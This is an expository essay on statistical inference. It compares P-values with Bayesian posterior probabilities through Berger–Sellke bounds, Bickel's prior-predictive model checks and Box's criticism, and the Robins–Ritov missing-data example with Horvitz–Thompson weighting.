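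Berger and Sellke congratulated their opponents and then called the result another nail in the coffin of P-values. A P-value of 0.05 can be taken roughly at face value in a one-sided problem, but it has to be multiplied by ten or more when the null is a point. Interval nulls fall somewhere between. A reader would need a different conversion for each kind of problem and, for point nulls, for each sample size. This is a serious objection to using the P-value as a universal scale of evidence, but anyone who raises it also concedes that in some problems the P-value does not exaggerate the evidence.

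### Small intervals, exact theories and sceptics

Berger and Sellke defended the spike with the example of a trial of vitamin C against the common cold. Most people are ready to believe that the vitamin is harmless, and many suspect that it does little or nothing. A prior that spreads the probability of "no benefit" evenly over harmful effects would misrepresent these beliefs. They also suggested that many one-sided tests are not really tests, because anyone choosing between two treatments wants to know how much better one is. They admitted to making this last argument "only halfheartedly", given how varied the uses of P-values are.

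Few effects are exactly zero, and Berger and Sellke agreed that exact nulls are rarely realistic, with extrasensory perception as a possible exception. They treat the point null as an approximation to the hypothesis that the effect is negligible. Their Theorem 9 gives a condition under which the approximation costs nothing. Let the null be that the mean lies within b of 0, and let σ be the standard deviation of one observation. If

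|z − b√n/σ| ≥ 1,

and if the prior within each hypothesis may be any symmetric distribution, then the Bayes factor bound and the lowest posterior probability are exactly the same as for the point null.

The condition means that the estimate lies at least one standard error outside the interval. For the 50 observations and z = 1.96, b can be as large as 0.96 standard errors, or 0.136 standard deviations, without changing the null's lowest probability of 0.227. The proof uses the fact that the normal curve is convex more than one standard error from its peak. Two values equally far above and below 0 therefore have a higher average likelihood than 0, so the prior within the interval that gives the null its lowest probability puts all its mass on 0.

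Spreading the spike out can even raise the posterior probability of the null. Suppose the investigator replaces the spike with a narrow normal distribution around 0, with a standard deviation of 0.07, or half a standard error. After z = 1.96, the probability that the true mean came from this narrow distribution is 0.59, compared with 0.52 for the spike. Objecting only that no effect is ever exactly zero therefore does not remove the conflict, which comes from concentrating prior probability within about a standard error of zero.

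But a standard error shrinks as the sample grows, and with 10,000 observations, 0.96 standard errors is less than 0.01 standard deviations. An observed mean of 0.05 would be five standard errors from 0, even though a doctor might consider it negligible. With the same prior as before, the Bayes factor against an exact null would be about 2,700. Berger and Sellke acknowledge that a point can be a poor substitute for a small interval when the sample is enormous. In such samples, the spike is appropriate only for a hypothesis that might hold almost exactly, such as Einstein's law of gravitation in Jeffreys's Venus example.

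*Redefine Statistical Significance Part X*, a post by the psychologists Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, defends testing the point null even when it is not approximately true. They say that the null represents a sceptic who doubts that an effect exists. They argue that if a researcher's data cannot discredit even a wildly inaccurate hypothesis, the data must be underwhelming. This is a reason to report a Bayes factor against the null, but not to give the null a prior probability of one half, because the researcher in their story already considers it false and only the sceptic needs to put prior mass on it.

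Berger and Sellke also gave a more practical defence. They argued that researchers constantly test point nulls, whether or not they should, and that statisticians have more control over how a problem is analysed than how it is formulated. Berger and Sellke found it awkward to excuse a bad analysis because the formulation is often wrong. Casella and Berger preferred to change the formulation. They considered hypothesis tests inappropriate for most problems of this kind and advised researchers to report a confidence interval "and be done with it".

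Error Statistics' *Why significance testers should reject the argument to redefine statistical significance* (2017) points out that the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test matters far more to a Bayesian who uses a spike than to a frequentist. For the 50 observations, switching from a one-sided to a two-sided test doubles the P-value, from 0.025 to 0.05. The corresponding Bayesian switch, from a smooth prior to one with a spike, multiplies the null's probability by 20.

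### P-values as probabilities of the wrong direction

Jeffreys called the usual arguments for P-values absurd, but he accepted tail areas for judging the sign of a difference. In a passage that Wagenmakers and Ly quote, he says that for a normal estimate with a known standard error, the tail area is the probability that the estimated difference has the wrong sign. He adds the condition that there is no question whether the difference is zero. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* gives the same interpretation under a diffuse prior and calls this probability the local false sign rate.

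A flat prior is hard to believe because it makes absurdly large effects as likely as modest ones. Casella and Berger's theorem shows that if the prior is instead smooth, symmetric about 0 and single-peaked, the one-sided P-value is a lower limit on the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign. For z = 1.96 the limit is 0.025. A normal prior gives a probability of 0.083 if its standard deviation is one standard error, 0.040 if it is two, and 0.029 if it is four. The limit is therefore close to the actual probability unless the prior is narrow.

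An epidemiologist can report this limit without having to defend any particular prior. The limit is most informative when the P-value is large, although researchers usually regard smaller P-values as more informative. A two-sided P-value of 0.32 means that, under any such prior, there is at least a 16% chance that the effect is in the direction opposite to the one observed. A two-sided P-value of 0.012 means only that this chance is at least 0.6%, and it could be much higher.

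This reading avoids the spike, which many epidemiologists would find hard to justify. A spike of one half assigns a 50% probability to the effect being exactly zero. A well-tested physical law might support that probability, but most studies of diets or drug side effects have no comparable support for it. A researcher can be cautious about unproved effects, and demand good evidence before acting, without believing that half of all effects are zero.

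The reading depends on a smooth prior. With the original spike, the 50 observations give a probability of 0.52 that the mean is exactly 0, 0.47 that it is positive and 0.013 that it is negative. The probability of a negative mean is below the supposed limit of 0.025, but the probability that the mean is 0 or negative is 0.53. An investigator who thinks the mean could be exactly 0 therefore has to specify whether "the wrong direction" includes 0.

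Marsman and Wagenmakers (2017), in *Three insights from a Bayesian interpretation of the one-sided P value*, accept that the one-sided P-value approximates a posterior probability. They call it a test of direction, to be used only when the null is already known to be false. They consider it biased as a measure of evidence against a point null. They also find that, at a fixed sample size, P-values and Bayesian tests of a point null are roughly linearly related, so a reader can convert one into the other.

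Wagenmakers and Gronau explain the difference with a children's board game in Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part VI*. Wagenmakers lost to his son Theo by five games to two. If each hypothesis spreads its prior evenly over the chances of winning that it allows, this score is 5.9 times as probable under the hypothesis that Theo is better as under the hypothesis that his father is better, but only 1.3 times as probable as under the hypothesis that they are equally good. It is easier to determine which player is better than whether they differ at all, because the first two hypotheses predict opposite results, while equal skill predicts many of the same scores as a slight advantage for Theo.

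They found the same pattern in a psychology experiment on flag priming with a P-value of 0.045. Wagenmakers and his colleagues accept that the direction of an effect can be worth testing. *Curiouser and Curiouser*, on Bayesian Spectacles, says that a Bayesian comparison of the two directions is often recommended and is relevant when the point null is not of interest.

### How common effects near zero are

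Both sides accept the mathematics, so disputes over a particular study are largely about which effects were plausible beforehand. Even a spike smaller than one half can matter. Suppose some share of the effects studied in a field are zero and the rest follow the smooth prior from the example. The table gives the probability that the mean is 0 or less after 50 observations with z = 1.96.

| Share of effects that are zero | Probability that the mean is 0 or less |
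|---|---|
| None | 0.026 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.037 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.53 |

If one effect in ten is zero, the probability is already about five times the one-sided P-value. An investigator therefore needs reason to believe that zero effects are rare before relying on that P-value, or that they are common before using a spike of one half.

Neither can find those grounds in the data from a single study, but the record of similar studies may help. Researchers can check whether many of the effects that later, larger studies measured precisely lie within a fraction of the original studies' standard errors from zero. There is no reason to expect a cluster of exact ties in the case of Allen's election, but a programme that screens untested compounds may well produce mostly negligible effects. If the recorded effects are spread smoothly over several standard errors, with no cluster near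 zero, the spike is unjustified and the one-sided P-value closely approximates the probability that the estimate has the wrong sign.

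## Testing the Bayesian model that disagrees with the P-value

A single study's result can be very improbable under a Bayesian model that assumes most effects in its field are zero, even though one study cannot show how often they are. *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Defended and Calibrated by Bayesian Model Checking* (Bickel, 2021) uses this point to defend P-values. Some Bayesian models leave the null hypothesis probable even after a tiny P-value. Bickel argues that these models gave such a small P-value a low probability before the data were seen, so an analyst who rejects null hypotheses because of improbable data should reject these models too.

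Let α be any threshold, and let P stand for the P-value before anyone has observed it. If the null is true, P is at most α with probability α, so Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(null | P ≤ α) = Pr(null) × α / Pr(P ≤ α).

The denominator is the probability of P ≤ α under the whole model, null and alternative together. The null keeps most of its prior probability only if this denominator is not much larger than α. In that case, if α is small, the model gave a low probability to the observed result, P ≤ α.

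This paragraph corrects two misprints in Bickel's numerical example. An analyst takes one observation from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 (Bickel prints 1, which does not fit his P-value). The null hypothesis is that the standard deviation is 1, the alternative is that it is 1.1, and the prior odds are 10 to 1 in favour of the null. The observation is 3, so the P-value is 0.0027. A P-value of 0.005 or less has a probability of 0.011 under the alternative, about twice its probability under the null. Learning that P ≤ 0.005 therefore lowers the null's probability only from 0.91 to 0.82.

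The model's probability for a P-value as small as the one observed is

(10/11) × 0.0027 + (1/11) × 0.0064 = 0.0030.

Bickel gets 0.005 because he uses 0.005 instead of the correct 0.003 in the first term. The correction strengthens his argument, since the model now fails at the 0.005 level. The null hypothesis was retained only because the alternative fit the observation almost as poorly. A standard deviation of 3 would have made the observation 18 times as probable as the null did.

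The value 0.0030 is a prior predictive P-value, which tests a whole Bayesian model, including its prior, just as an ordinary P-value tests a null hypothesis.

### Fisher's stars and Box's predictive check

Fisher had the same idea in 1956, in a passage Mayo quotes in *P-values disagree with posteriors?* He tested whether the stars of the Pleiades could be scattered at random and found a P-value of about 1 in 33,000. He then imagined someone adding that the prior odds were a million to one in favour of random scattering, which would leave posterior odds of about 30 to 1 in its favour. Fisher accepted the arithmetic but thought it left the improbable cluster unexplained. He wrote that if the million-to-one claim were treated as a hypothesis, the observations would reject it at almost the same level of significance as random scattering. He was right about the level, because even if every other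 theory made the cluster certain, the cluster's probability under a model combining those theories with random scattering at these prior odds would be only 1/33,000 plus 1/1,000,000, or about 1 in 32,000.

The statistician George Box made such tests a regular part of Bayesian analysis. Box (1980), in *Sampling and Bayes' Inference in Scientific Modelling and Robustness*, divides a model into a part for estimation and a part for criticism. For data y and a parameter θ,

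p(y, θ) = p(θ | y) × p(y).

The first factor is the posterior distribution, which an analyst uses to estimate θ. The second is the predictive distribution, which she can calculate before the experiment by averaging p(y | θ) over the prior. She cannot use the posterior to find out that the model is wrong, because calculating it assumes the model is right. Box therefore used the predictive distribution to calculate the probability of getting data no more probable than those observed.

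*An Apology for Ecumenism in Statistics* (Box, 1982) gives an example with ten trials. The prior for the success rate has a mean of 0.2 and carries as much weight as 20 earlier trials. Three successes give a predictive probability of 0.49 (Box prints 0.42), so the analyst has no reason to doubt the model. Eight successes give 0.0013, which is a strong reason to doubt it. If she kept the model anyway, she would report a posterior mean of 0.4, far from both the prior mean and the observed rate of 0.8.

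Box then concentrated the prior ever more tightly on 0.2. In the limit, the posterior stays at 0.2 whatever the data, and the predictive check becomes the standard binomial significance test. Box called this the "most satisfactory justification" for that test. On his view, an ordinary P-value tests a Bayesian model that gives the null all of the prior probability. Bickel instead tests models that give the null only part of it.

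Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for prior-data conflict*, distinguish two ways a Bayesian model can fail. The data may not have come from the sampling model, or the prior may put most of its probability on parameter values that the data make implausible, a problem they call prior–data conflict. A bad sampling model has to be replaced, whereas enough data will overcome a bad prior. They test the prior by applying Box's check to a sufficient summary of the data, such as the average of a normal sample. Evans (2019), in *The Measurement of Statistical Evidence as the Basis for Statistical Reasoning*, recommends checking the sampling model first, and checking the prior only if the sampling model passes.

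All these checks predict the data from the prior. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) also describes posterior predictive checks, which predict new data from the posterior. These test the model against the same data used to fit it, so they are less likely to reveal a bad prior.

### An upper limit on the null's probability

Bickel's theorem turns his argument into an upper limit. Write F(x) for the model's probability of a P-value of x or less, and let p be the observed P-value. The model passes its check at level γ if F(p) is greater than γ. Suppose that it passes and that p is at most α. Every P-value of p or less is also α or less, so F(α) ≥ F(p) > γ. Putting γ in place of the larger F(α) in Bayes' theorem gives

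Pr(null | P ≤ α) = Pr(null) × α/F(α) < Pr(null) × α/γ.

Bickel applies this to the Higgs boson and to O'Hagan's question of whether even a five-sigma result could be illusory. The two-sided P-value is about 0.0000005. With α = 0.000005, γ = 0.005 and a prior probability of 10/11 for the null, the limit is

(10/11) × 0.000005/0.005 ≈ 0.001.

The theorem holds for any α greater than or equal to p, so an analyst can set α equal to p, which lowers the limit to about 0.0001.

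A version of the limit holds without a prior probability for the null. Small P-values are at least as probable under the alternative as under the whole model, so the probability of P ≤ α under the alternative is also above γ. The Bayes factor against the null from learning that P ≤ α therefore exceeds γ/α, which is 1,000 in the first Higgs calculation.

The limit is below the null's prior probability only if α is smaller than γ. With P = 0.05 and γ = 0.05, a null with a prior probability of 0.5 has a limit of 0.5, so the theorem gives no reason to doubt it. If P is 0.001 instead, the limit is 0.01. Bickel accepts that a P-value slightly under 0.05 does not make the null improbable, and his defence concerns much smaller P-values.

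### Models that pass and still favour the null

The theorem limits the null's probability given that P is at most α. An investigator usually knows the exact P-value, and in the example with 50 observations, learning it raised the null's probability from 0.06 to 0.52. With a spike of one half at 0, the model gives P ≤ 0.05 a probability of

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.78 = 0.42,

so it passes easily. Box's check on z also gives 0.42, because the predictive density of z falls steadily on both sides of 0.

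The next table keeps the same prior and holds z at 1.96 while the sample size changes.

| Observations | Model's probability of P ≤ 0.05 | Null's probability given only P ≤ 0.05 | Null's probability given z = 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.083 | 0.37 |
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.060 | 0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.52 | 0.048 | 0.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 0.048 | 0.993 |

The model passes the check more easily as its disagreement with the P-value grows. With 10,000 observations, z has an even chance of being more than 67 away from 0 under the alternative. A z of 1.96 is surprisingly small under the alternative, but only large values of z count against the model in this check.

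A null can therefore remain probable for two reasons. In Bickel's example with standard deviations, neither hypothesis made the observation likely, and the model fails the test. The model passes in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, the case critics of P-values usually have in mind, where the alternative made much more extreme observations likely. *Bayesian Hypothesis Assessment in Two-arm Trials Using Relative Belief Ratios* (2014) warns that an analyst can avoid prior–data conflict by choosing a diffuse prior and still bias the analysis. Bailey and Box (1980), in *Some Aspects of Model Estimation and Model Criticism*, likewise found that an analyst cannot formally check a normal mean against a sufficiently vague prior.

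The five-sigma limit has the same gap. A prior about 270,000 standard errors wide would be absurd for the Higgs boson, but it gives a Bayes factor of 1 at z = 5, so the null keeps its prior probability of 0.91. The model still passes the test at the 0.005 level because it assigns a probability of 0.09 to a P-value as small as the one at z = 5.

Bickel seems to overlook this gap in an example about extrasensory perception. In 104,490,000 trials with an expected success rate of one half, there were 52,263,471 successes, for a P-value of 0.0003. The statistician Luis Pericchi had reported that a null with even prior odds would have a posterior probability above 0.95. Bickel's limit with γ = 0.005 is 0.03, and he concludes that Pericchi's model would "miserably fail the check". But Pericchi's figure is the null's probability given the exact count, while Bickel's limit applies to its probability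 given only that P ≤ 0.0003. If the alternative spreads its prior evenly over all success rates, for example, the null has a probability of 0.92 given the count, yet the model passes the check because it gives P ≤ 0.0003 a probability of about 0.5.

### Objections to the check

Bickel's reviewers objected that he used P ≤ α instead of the exact data. He answers that the exact calculation requires a detailed prior for the alternative, and that reasonable priors may vary too much for the result to be conclusive. Lower bounds such as those of Sellke and colleagues do not help, because only an upper bound can show that a null is improbable.

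This explains why an upper limit would be useful, but not why an investigator who knows that P = 0.0003 should reason as if she knew only that P ≤ 0.0003. Bickel concedes that the exact P-value is the better choice when enough is known about the model. He also reports that estimates based on P ≤ p are worse at identifying true nulls than estimates based on the exact P-value in studies with many tests. The defence therefore requires discarding part of the data, which is what Berger and Sellke objected to in the use of tail areas.

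In a second post, *Bickel’s defense of significance testing on the basis of Bayesian model checking*, Mayo points out that the check also uses tail areas and so violates the likelihood principle. She asks whether Bayesians are bound to accept that principle. Box had already answered that it applies only while the analyst assumes that the model is true. An analyst who asks whether the model could have produced the data at all has to consider what other data it could have produced. Box accepted that the stopping rule would then affect the check, though not the posterior.

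A Bayesian might prefer to compare the model with its rivals. Box replied that this works only for rivals someone has thought of. Suppose three models have posterior probabilities of 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. If a fourth, unconsidered model is a thousand times as probable as the first three combined, the third model's probability drops to about 0.001. A predictive check might have exposed the third model's faults before anyone thought of the fourth.

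Bickel admits that the level γ is arbitrary. He uses 0.005 in most examples and notes that raising it to 0.05 would divide the limit by ten. He defends using a threshold because an analyst must either revise a model or keep it, but he sees no reason to use the same threshold everywhere. Box, too, wanted a rough comparison of signal with noise rather than a formal test.

Passing the check is weak support for a model. *Why checking model assumptions using null hypothesis significance tests does not suffice* (Tijmstra, 2018) describes a researcher comparing how fast boys and girls solve spatial problems. A test for equal variances gives P = 0.060, so she assumes the variances are equal and finds a significant difference in speed (P = 0.044). Without that assumption, P is 0.095. Tijmstra argues that a non-significant check does not show how plausible an assumption is, and that keeping a bad assumption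 usually does more harm than rejecting a good one. This favours a larger γ, but then more good models will fail.

A failed check doesn't tell the analyst which model to use instead. In *Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict*, Bickel (2014) called this the main drawback of model checking and proposed checking a large class of models and basing conclusions on all those that pass. Evans would replace a failed prior with a more weakly informative one, and repeat this until the conflict disappears. In *Avoiding prior–data conflict in regression models via mixture priors*, Egidi, Pauli and Torelli (2022) call the choice of what to do next hard, and propose a prior that mixes several components. For a point null, Evans's remedy can make the disagreement with the P-value worse, because widening the alternative's prior eventually raises the null's probability.

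Sometimes the analyst should keep a model that fails the test. Suppose a company screens a million compounds and knows from long experience that one in a thousand is active. About 1,000 inactive compounds will have P-values of 0.001 or less, and so will at most 1,000 active ones. A compound with such a P-value therefore has at least an even chance of being inactive. Under the model, the probability that P ≤ 0.001 is at most 0.002, so the model fails at the 0.005 level whenever a compound has a P-value that small. But the prior is a known frequency, and the company expected about this many small P-values. Mayo mentions screening as a case in which the charge that P-values exaggerate the evidence might hold despite Bickel's argument.

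A model also cannot pass at the 0.005 level after a tiny P-value if its prior probability for the null is above about 99.5%. Bickel says his limit would not apply to extrasensory perception if the experimenters could rule out systematic error, because the null's prior probability would then be too high. Whether to abandon such a prior depends on where it came from. Charles Twardy, commenting on Mayo's first post, contrasts the case against extrasensory perception, which rests on a century of failed or vanishing results, with Fisher's prior odds of a million to one, which seem to have no basis. If Fisher had chosen 100,000 to one, the posterior odds in favor of randomly placed stars would have been only 3 to 1.

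### The probability of getting the sign wrong

Bickel's companion paper takes a different approach and conditions on the exact P-value. Bickel (2020), in *Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Interpreted and Calibrated by Estimating Probabilities*, estimates the probability that an effect does not have the sign of its estimate. This can happen because the effect is zero or because it has the opposite sign. If q is the null's posterior probability and p the two-sided P-value, his estimate is

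probability of a sign error = q + (1 − q) × p/2.

The second term uses the one-sided P-value, p/2, as the probability that the effect, if not zero, has the opposite sign. Bickel supports this with Casella and Berger's result for smooth priors. For the 50 observations, q is 0.52 and the formula gives 0.53, which agrees with the direct calculation.

When an analyst has no detailed prior, Bickel suggests calculating q from Sellke and colleagues' bound, 1/(−e p ln p), as if it were the actual Bayes factor. This makes q depend only on the P-value and the null's prior probability.

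| Prior probability of the null | Sign error if P = 0.05 | Sign error if P = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.0032 |
| 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.070 |
| 10/11 | 0.81 | 0.42 |

The first row is the one-sided P-value. Towards the bottom, nearly all the sign-error probability comes from the chance that the effect is zero. Bickel describes this as a continuum between significance testing and traditional Bayesian testing, and hopes researchers will argue about the null's prior probability in their own field rather than about which school is right. He would also shrink the estimated effect towards zero in proportion to the probability of a sign error. At even prior odds, this would reduce the average from 0.277 to 0.19 standard deviations.

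Using a bound as an estimate can make q too low. Bickel replies in the 2019 working version that the bound is close to the estimated Bayes factors for many studies in epidemiology, genetics and ecology, but it is not close in the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. For z = 1.96 and even prior odds, the table gives a sign-error probability of 0.31 at every sample size, whereas the model with 10,000 observations gives 0.94. Bickel also writes in the working version that the null's probability given P ≤ p is a highly biased estimate of its probability given the exact P-value, although his other paper limits the probability given P ≤ p.

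## When the likelihood omits what the analyst knows

A Bayesian model can pass a predictive check and still give a badly wrong answer if its likelihood omits something the analyst knows about how she got her data. In 1997 the epidemiologist James Robins and the statistician Ya'acov Ritov published the best-known example, in which the analyst knows each person's probability of having their outcome observed. A frequentist can use these probabilities to get a valid estimate and P-value, but they cancel out of many Bayesians' calculations.

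### Outcomes missing with known probability

An investigator wants to know what share of a population would test positive for an infection. She draws n people at random and records each person's characteristics, X. The test is expensive, so she tests only some of them, selecting each person at random with a probability π(X) that she set herself. Let R be 1 for the people she tests and 0 for the others, and let Y be 1 for a person who would test positive and 0 otherwise. She sees Y only when R is 1. The unknown probability that a person with characteristics X would test positive is θ(X), and she wants its population average, ψ. Robins and Wasserman (2012) use essentially this example in *Robins and Wasserman Respond to a Nobel Prize Winner*, a reply to the economist Christopher Sims.

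Among people with the same X, the device ignores Y, so each person contributes to the likelihood

π(X)^R (1 − π(X))^(1−R) × θ(X)^(RY) (1 − θ(X))^(R(1−Y)).

The first two factors are known numbers that are the same for every candidate function θ, so they cancel from every likelihood ratio and from Bayes' theorem. The other two factors equal 1 for anyone she did not test. If her prior for θ takes no account of π, her posterior is therefore the same whatever testing rule produced the data. The likelihood principle requires this, since changing the rule only multiplies the likelihood function by a constant.

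A frequentist can use the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, a standard tool of survey sampling that weights each observed outcome by 1/π(X):

estimate of ψ = (1/n) Σ RY/π(X).

Someone who had a one in ten chance of being tested stands in for ten people. Given X, RY equals 1 with probability π(X)θ(X), and dividing by π(X) leaves an average of θ(X). The estimate is therefore unbiased whatever the function θ may be. The square of RY/π(X) averages θ(X)/π(X), so

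variance = (1/n) × [average of θ(X)/π(X) − ψ²] ≤ 1/(nδ),

where δ is the smallest testing probability.

Suppose X records only which of two equally large groups a person belongs to. The investigator tests 90% of the first group, where 20% are positive, and 10% of the second, where 80% are positive. With 1,000 people and every count at its expected value, she gets these results.

| | First group | Second group | Total |
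|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Tested | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Positive among those tested | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Positive after weighting by 1/π | 100 | 400 | 500 |

The unweighted share of positive tests is 130/500, or 0.26. The weighted estimate is 500/1,000, or 0.5, which is the true value. Its standard error is 0.062, below the bound of 0.1. Dividing the difference between the estimate and a hypothesised ψ by an estimated standard error gives a z-statistic and hence a P-value that is valid in large samples without any model of θ. Robins and Wasserman also give a 95% interval with guaranteed coverage at every sample size. Here it extends 0.43 either side of the estimate, compared with 0.12 for the usual approximation.

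### More covariate patterns than people

With two groups, a Bayesian can estimate the overall rate without the testing probabilities, because she sees enough outcomes in each group to learn its rate directly. If she gives each group's rate its own flat prior, the posterior means are 0.20 and 0.79. She knows that the groups are equally large, so she averages the two means and gets 0.495, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.03, about half the standard error of the weighted estimate.

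Now suppose that X records 30 yes-or-no characteristics, which gives about a billion possible patterns. A complicated rule assigns a testing probability of 0.9 to half of the patterns and 0.1 to the other half, and the average rates in the two halves are still 0.2 and 0.8. In a sample of 1,000 people, hardly any two will share a pattern, so the data contain no outcome for the vast majority of patterns and rarely more than one for the others.

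If the analyst gives every pattern its own independent flat prior, the posterior for an untested pattern is the same as its prior. Because ψ averages a billion independent rates, its prior standard deviation is less than 0.00001, and she is almost certain that ψ is about 0.5 before she sees any data. Any 500 test results would leave her estimate almost unchanged, so it is correct in this example only by luck.

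She could instead assume that all the rates vary around an unknown common mean, so that each result gives information about the rest. *Inverse Probability Weighting* (Datta and Polson, 2026) describes an estimator of this kind that Li proposed in 2010. With a flat prior on the common mean, it gives (130 + 1)/(500 + 2), or 0.26. The true value is about 12 posterior standard deviations from this estimate. A predictive check on the number of positive tests would not expose the error, since the flat prior makes every number equally probable.

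Robins and Ritov proved that no estimator that ignores π can be uniformly consistent, so no sample size, however large, guarantees that such an estimator will be close to the truth for every possible θ and π. Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2012) give a short proof in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models* (this is Peter Bickel, not the author of the model check in the previous section). They divide the possible values of a single covariate into far more cells than there are people, so that almost certainly no two people share a cell. In each cell, the testing probability is 3/4 in one half and 1/4 in the other, and which half has the higher probability varies at random from cell to cell.

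In one population, everyone has a 5/8 chance of being positive. In another, each person's chance of being positive equals their probability of being tested, so ψ is 1/2. The investigator tests half the people in either population. In the second, the share of positives among those she tests is

(3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4)/(3/4 + 1/4) = 5/8,

the same as in the first. With at most one person in each cell, an analyst who does not know the testing probabilities cannot tell the populations apart, even though their true averages differ. An analyst who uses those probabilities can do so easily. In the second population, people with a testing probability of 3/4 are positive three times as often as people with a probability of 1/4.

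The analyst can avoid this result by assuming that θ is smooth, so that similar people have similar rates. Ritov and colleagues agree that if θ is smooth enough, a Bayesian estimate works well, and better than the weighted one. But the more covariates there are, the smoother θ has to be for one person's result to be a useful guide to another's. Robins and Wasserman consider a case with 100,000 covariates and 1,000 people, and argue that assuming that much smoothness would itself cause a large bias.

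### Whether a prior should ignore the testing probabilities

The argument applies to a Bayesian whose beliefs about θ would not change if she learned π. Robins, Hernán and Wasserman (2014) defend such beliefs with an example in *On Bayesian estimation of marginal structural models*. A health insurer wants to predict how many of its members will have a heart attack next year. It has data from an epidemiologist who followed 5,000 patients and oversampled those he thought were at high risk based on 300 risk factors. The insurer hires the world's leading heart expert to analyse the data. Learning the sampling probabilities would not change her opinion about anyone's risk, because they reflect only the beliefs of someone who knows less than she does.

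She may still be confident that the epidemiologist sampled high-risk patients more often, since he has read the experts' work. Independence here means only that she would learn nothing new about θ from π. Robins and Ritov extended the argument to analysts who are not experts. Such an analyst can first question the epidemiologist about everything he knows about the risks, after which she learns nothing more from his sampling probabilities.

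Linero (2021), in *In Nonparametric and High-Dimensional Models, Bayesian Ignorability is an Informative Prior*, objects to independent priors on Bayesian grounds. The selection bias is the average outcome among tested people minus the average in the whole population. It equals the covariance of θ(X) and π(X) divided by the average of π(X), which in the example is −0.12/0.5, or −0.24. In a space with very many dimensions, two directions chosen independently at random are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. Likewise, functions drawn from independent priors are almost certain to be nearly uncorrelated, unless the priors build in some common pattern.

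With a billion independent flat priors, the selection bias has a prior standard deviation of about 0.000007, so the analyst has ruled out a bias of −0.24 before seeing any data. Linero finds the same effect in a regression model, where the prior variance of the selection bias shrinks in proportion to the number of covariates. He points out that measuring more covariates should not make the analyst more certain that the bias is small. So a prior that looks uninformative about each pattern can be extremely informative about the selection bias, which is the quantity that makes the problem difficult.

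Other Bayesians have replied that unrelated functions are unlikely to be strongly correlated by chance. Ritov and colleagues answer that such correlations are common when each function's neighbouring values resemble one another. For instance, two independent random walks each tend to drift in one direction, so their correlation over a long stretch is often far from zero.

They illustrate this with two unrelated pictures, a simulated jet of fluid and a human spine. They added noise to the first and used the second as weights for averaging its pixels. A Bayesian estimate cut the noisy picture's mean squared error by about 65%. But the weighted average calculated from the cleaned picture had a typical error of 19.0, compared with 1.04 for the noisy picture. The Bayesian method had slightly misestimated each pixel, and the errors accumulated instead of cancelling because the two pictures happened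 to be correlated.

Ritov and colleagues prove that if some estimator is uniformly accurate, the posterior is accurate at the same rate for a set of parameter values to which the prior gives probability 1. In their examples, the failures occur in a set of values to which the prior gives probability 0. This is reassuring for the heart expert if her prior describes her knowledge of 300 risk factors, but not for an analyst who assumed independence to simplify the calculation.

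### Priors that use the testing probabilities

A Bayesian can let π back in by making the prior for θ depend on it. Ritov and colleagues construct a prior under which the expected log odds of a positive result are roughly τ/π(X), where τ is a single unknown number. Writing p(X) for the corresponding probability, the best-fitting τ satisfies

Σ (Y − p(X))/π(X) = 0,

where the sum runs over the tested people. The weighted number of predicted positives must equal the weighted number of actual ones, so the estimate of ψ agrees closely with the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

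In the example, the equation requires the predicted rates for the two halves of the population to add up to 1, which happens only when τ is 0 and both rates are 0.5. The estimate of ψ is therefore correct, but the true rates are 0.2 and 0.8. Ritov and colleagues warn that this prior gives inconsistent estimates of other quantities, such as the average outcome among people with high testing probabilities. A Bayesian who uses the same posterior for every later question will make those errors.

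Sims's proposal avoids this fault. As Datta and Polson describe it, he divides the range of π into segments and treats θ as constant within each. The investigator then needs to estimate only a few values of θ, however many patterns there are. With two segments, she gets 0.2 and 0.8 for the two halves of the population and 0.5 overall. The method works because the people she tests at any given testing probability are a random sample of everyone with that probability.

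Sims also suggested discarding the original data and modelling only the values RY/π(X). A Bayesian analysis of those values yields a posterior for ψ centred near the weighted estimate. Robins and Wasserman find it odd for a Bayesian to throw data away. Robins had proposed something similar in 2004 as a compromise. In his proposal, a decision maker sees only a chosen summary of the data that depends on π, and applies her honest prior to that summary.

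*On that example of Robins and Ritov* (2022), a blog post by a Bayesian statistician, leaves the prior unchanged and uses the known testing probabilities only after computing the posterior. It combines them with each group's posterior to predict new samples, and obtains the Horvitz–Thompson estimator apart from a term described as small. That term is small only if the groups contain many observations or the prior is very wide. If each group has one normal observation, and the prior is centred at zero with the same standard deviation as the observation's error, the posterior mean is half the observation, so the final estimate would be half the Horvitz–Thompson estimate.

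Robins and Wasserman accept that the first three approaches can work, but call them "frequentist pursuit". They argue that an analyst who adjusts the prior or the data until the posterior matches a frequentist answer might as well use the frequentist method directly. This is a fair criticism of the prior based on τ/π(X), which nobody would choose as a description of infection rates, but it is less persuasive against Sims's segments. An investigator who wrote the testing rule may well suspect that it is related to infection, and can express that suspicion with a prior that lets θ vary with π. Linero recommends such priors because they describe reasonable beliefs about selection bias, and says explicitly that he is not trying to match a frequentist answer.

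The frequentist answer is not always good either. Datta and Polson simulated samples of 100 people with 1,000 patterns and testing probabilities π from 0.01 to 0.99. When θ ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and was unrelated to π, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator had a typical error of 0.15, compared with 0.07 for Li's estimator and 0.09 for a weighted estimator that grouped similar testing probabilities. In a second simulation, where θ partly depended on π, Li's estimator was biased and the grouped estimator was the most accurate.

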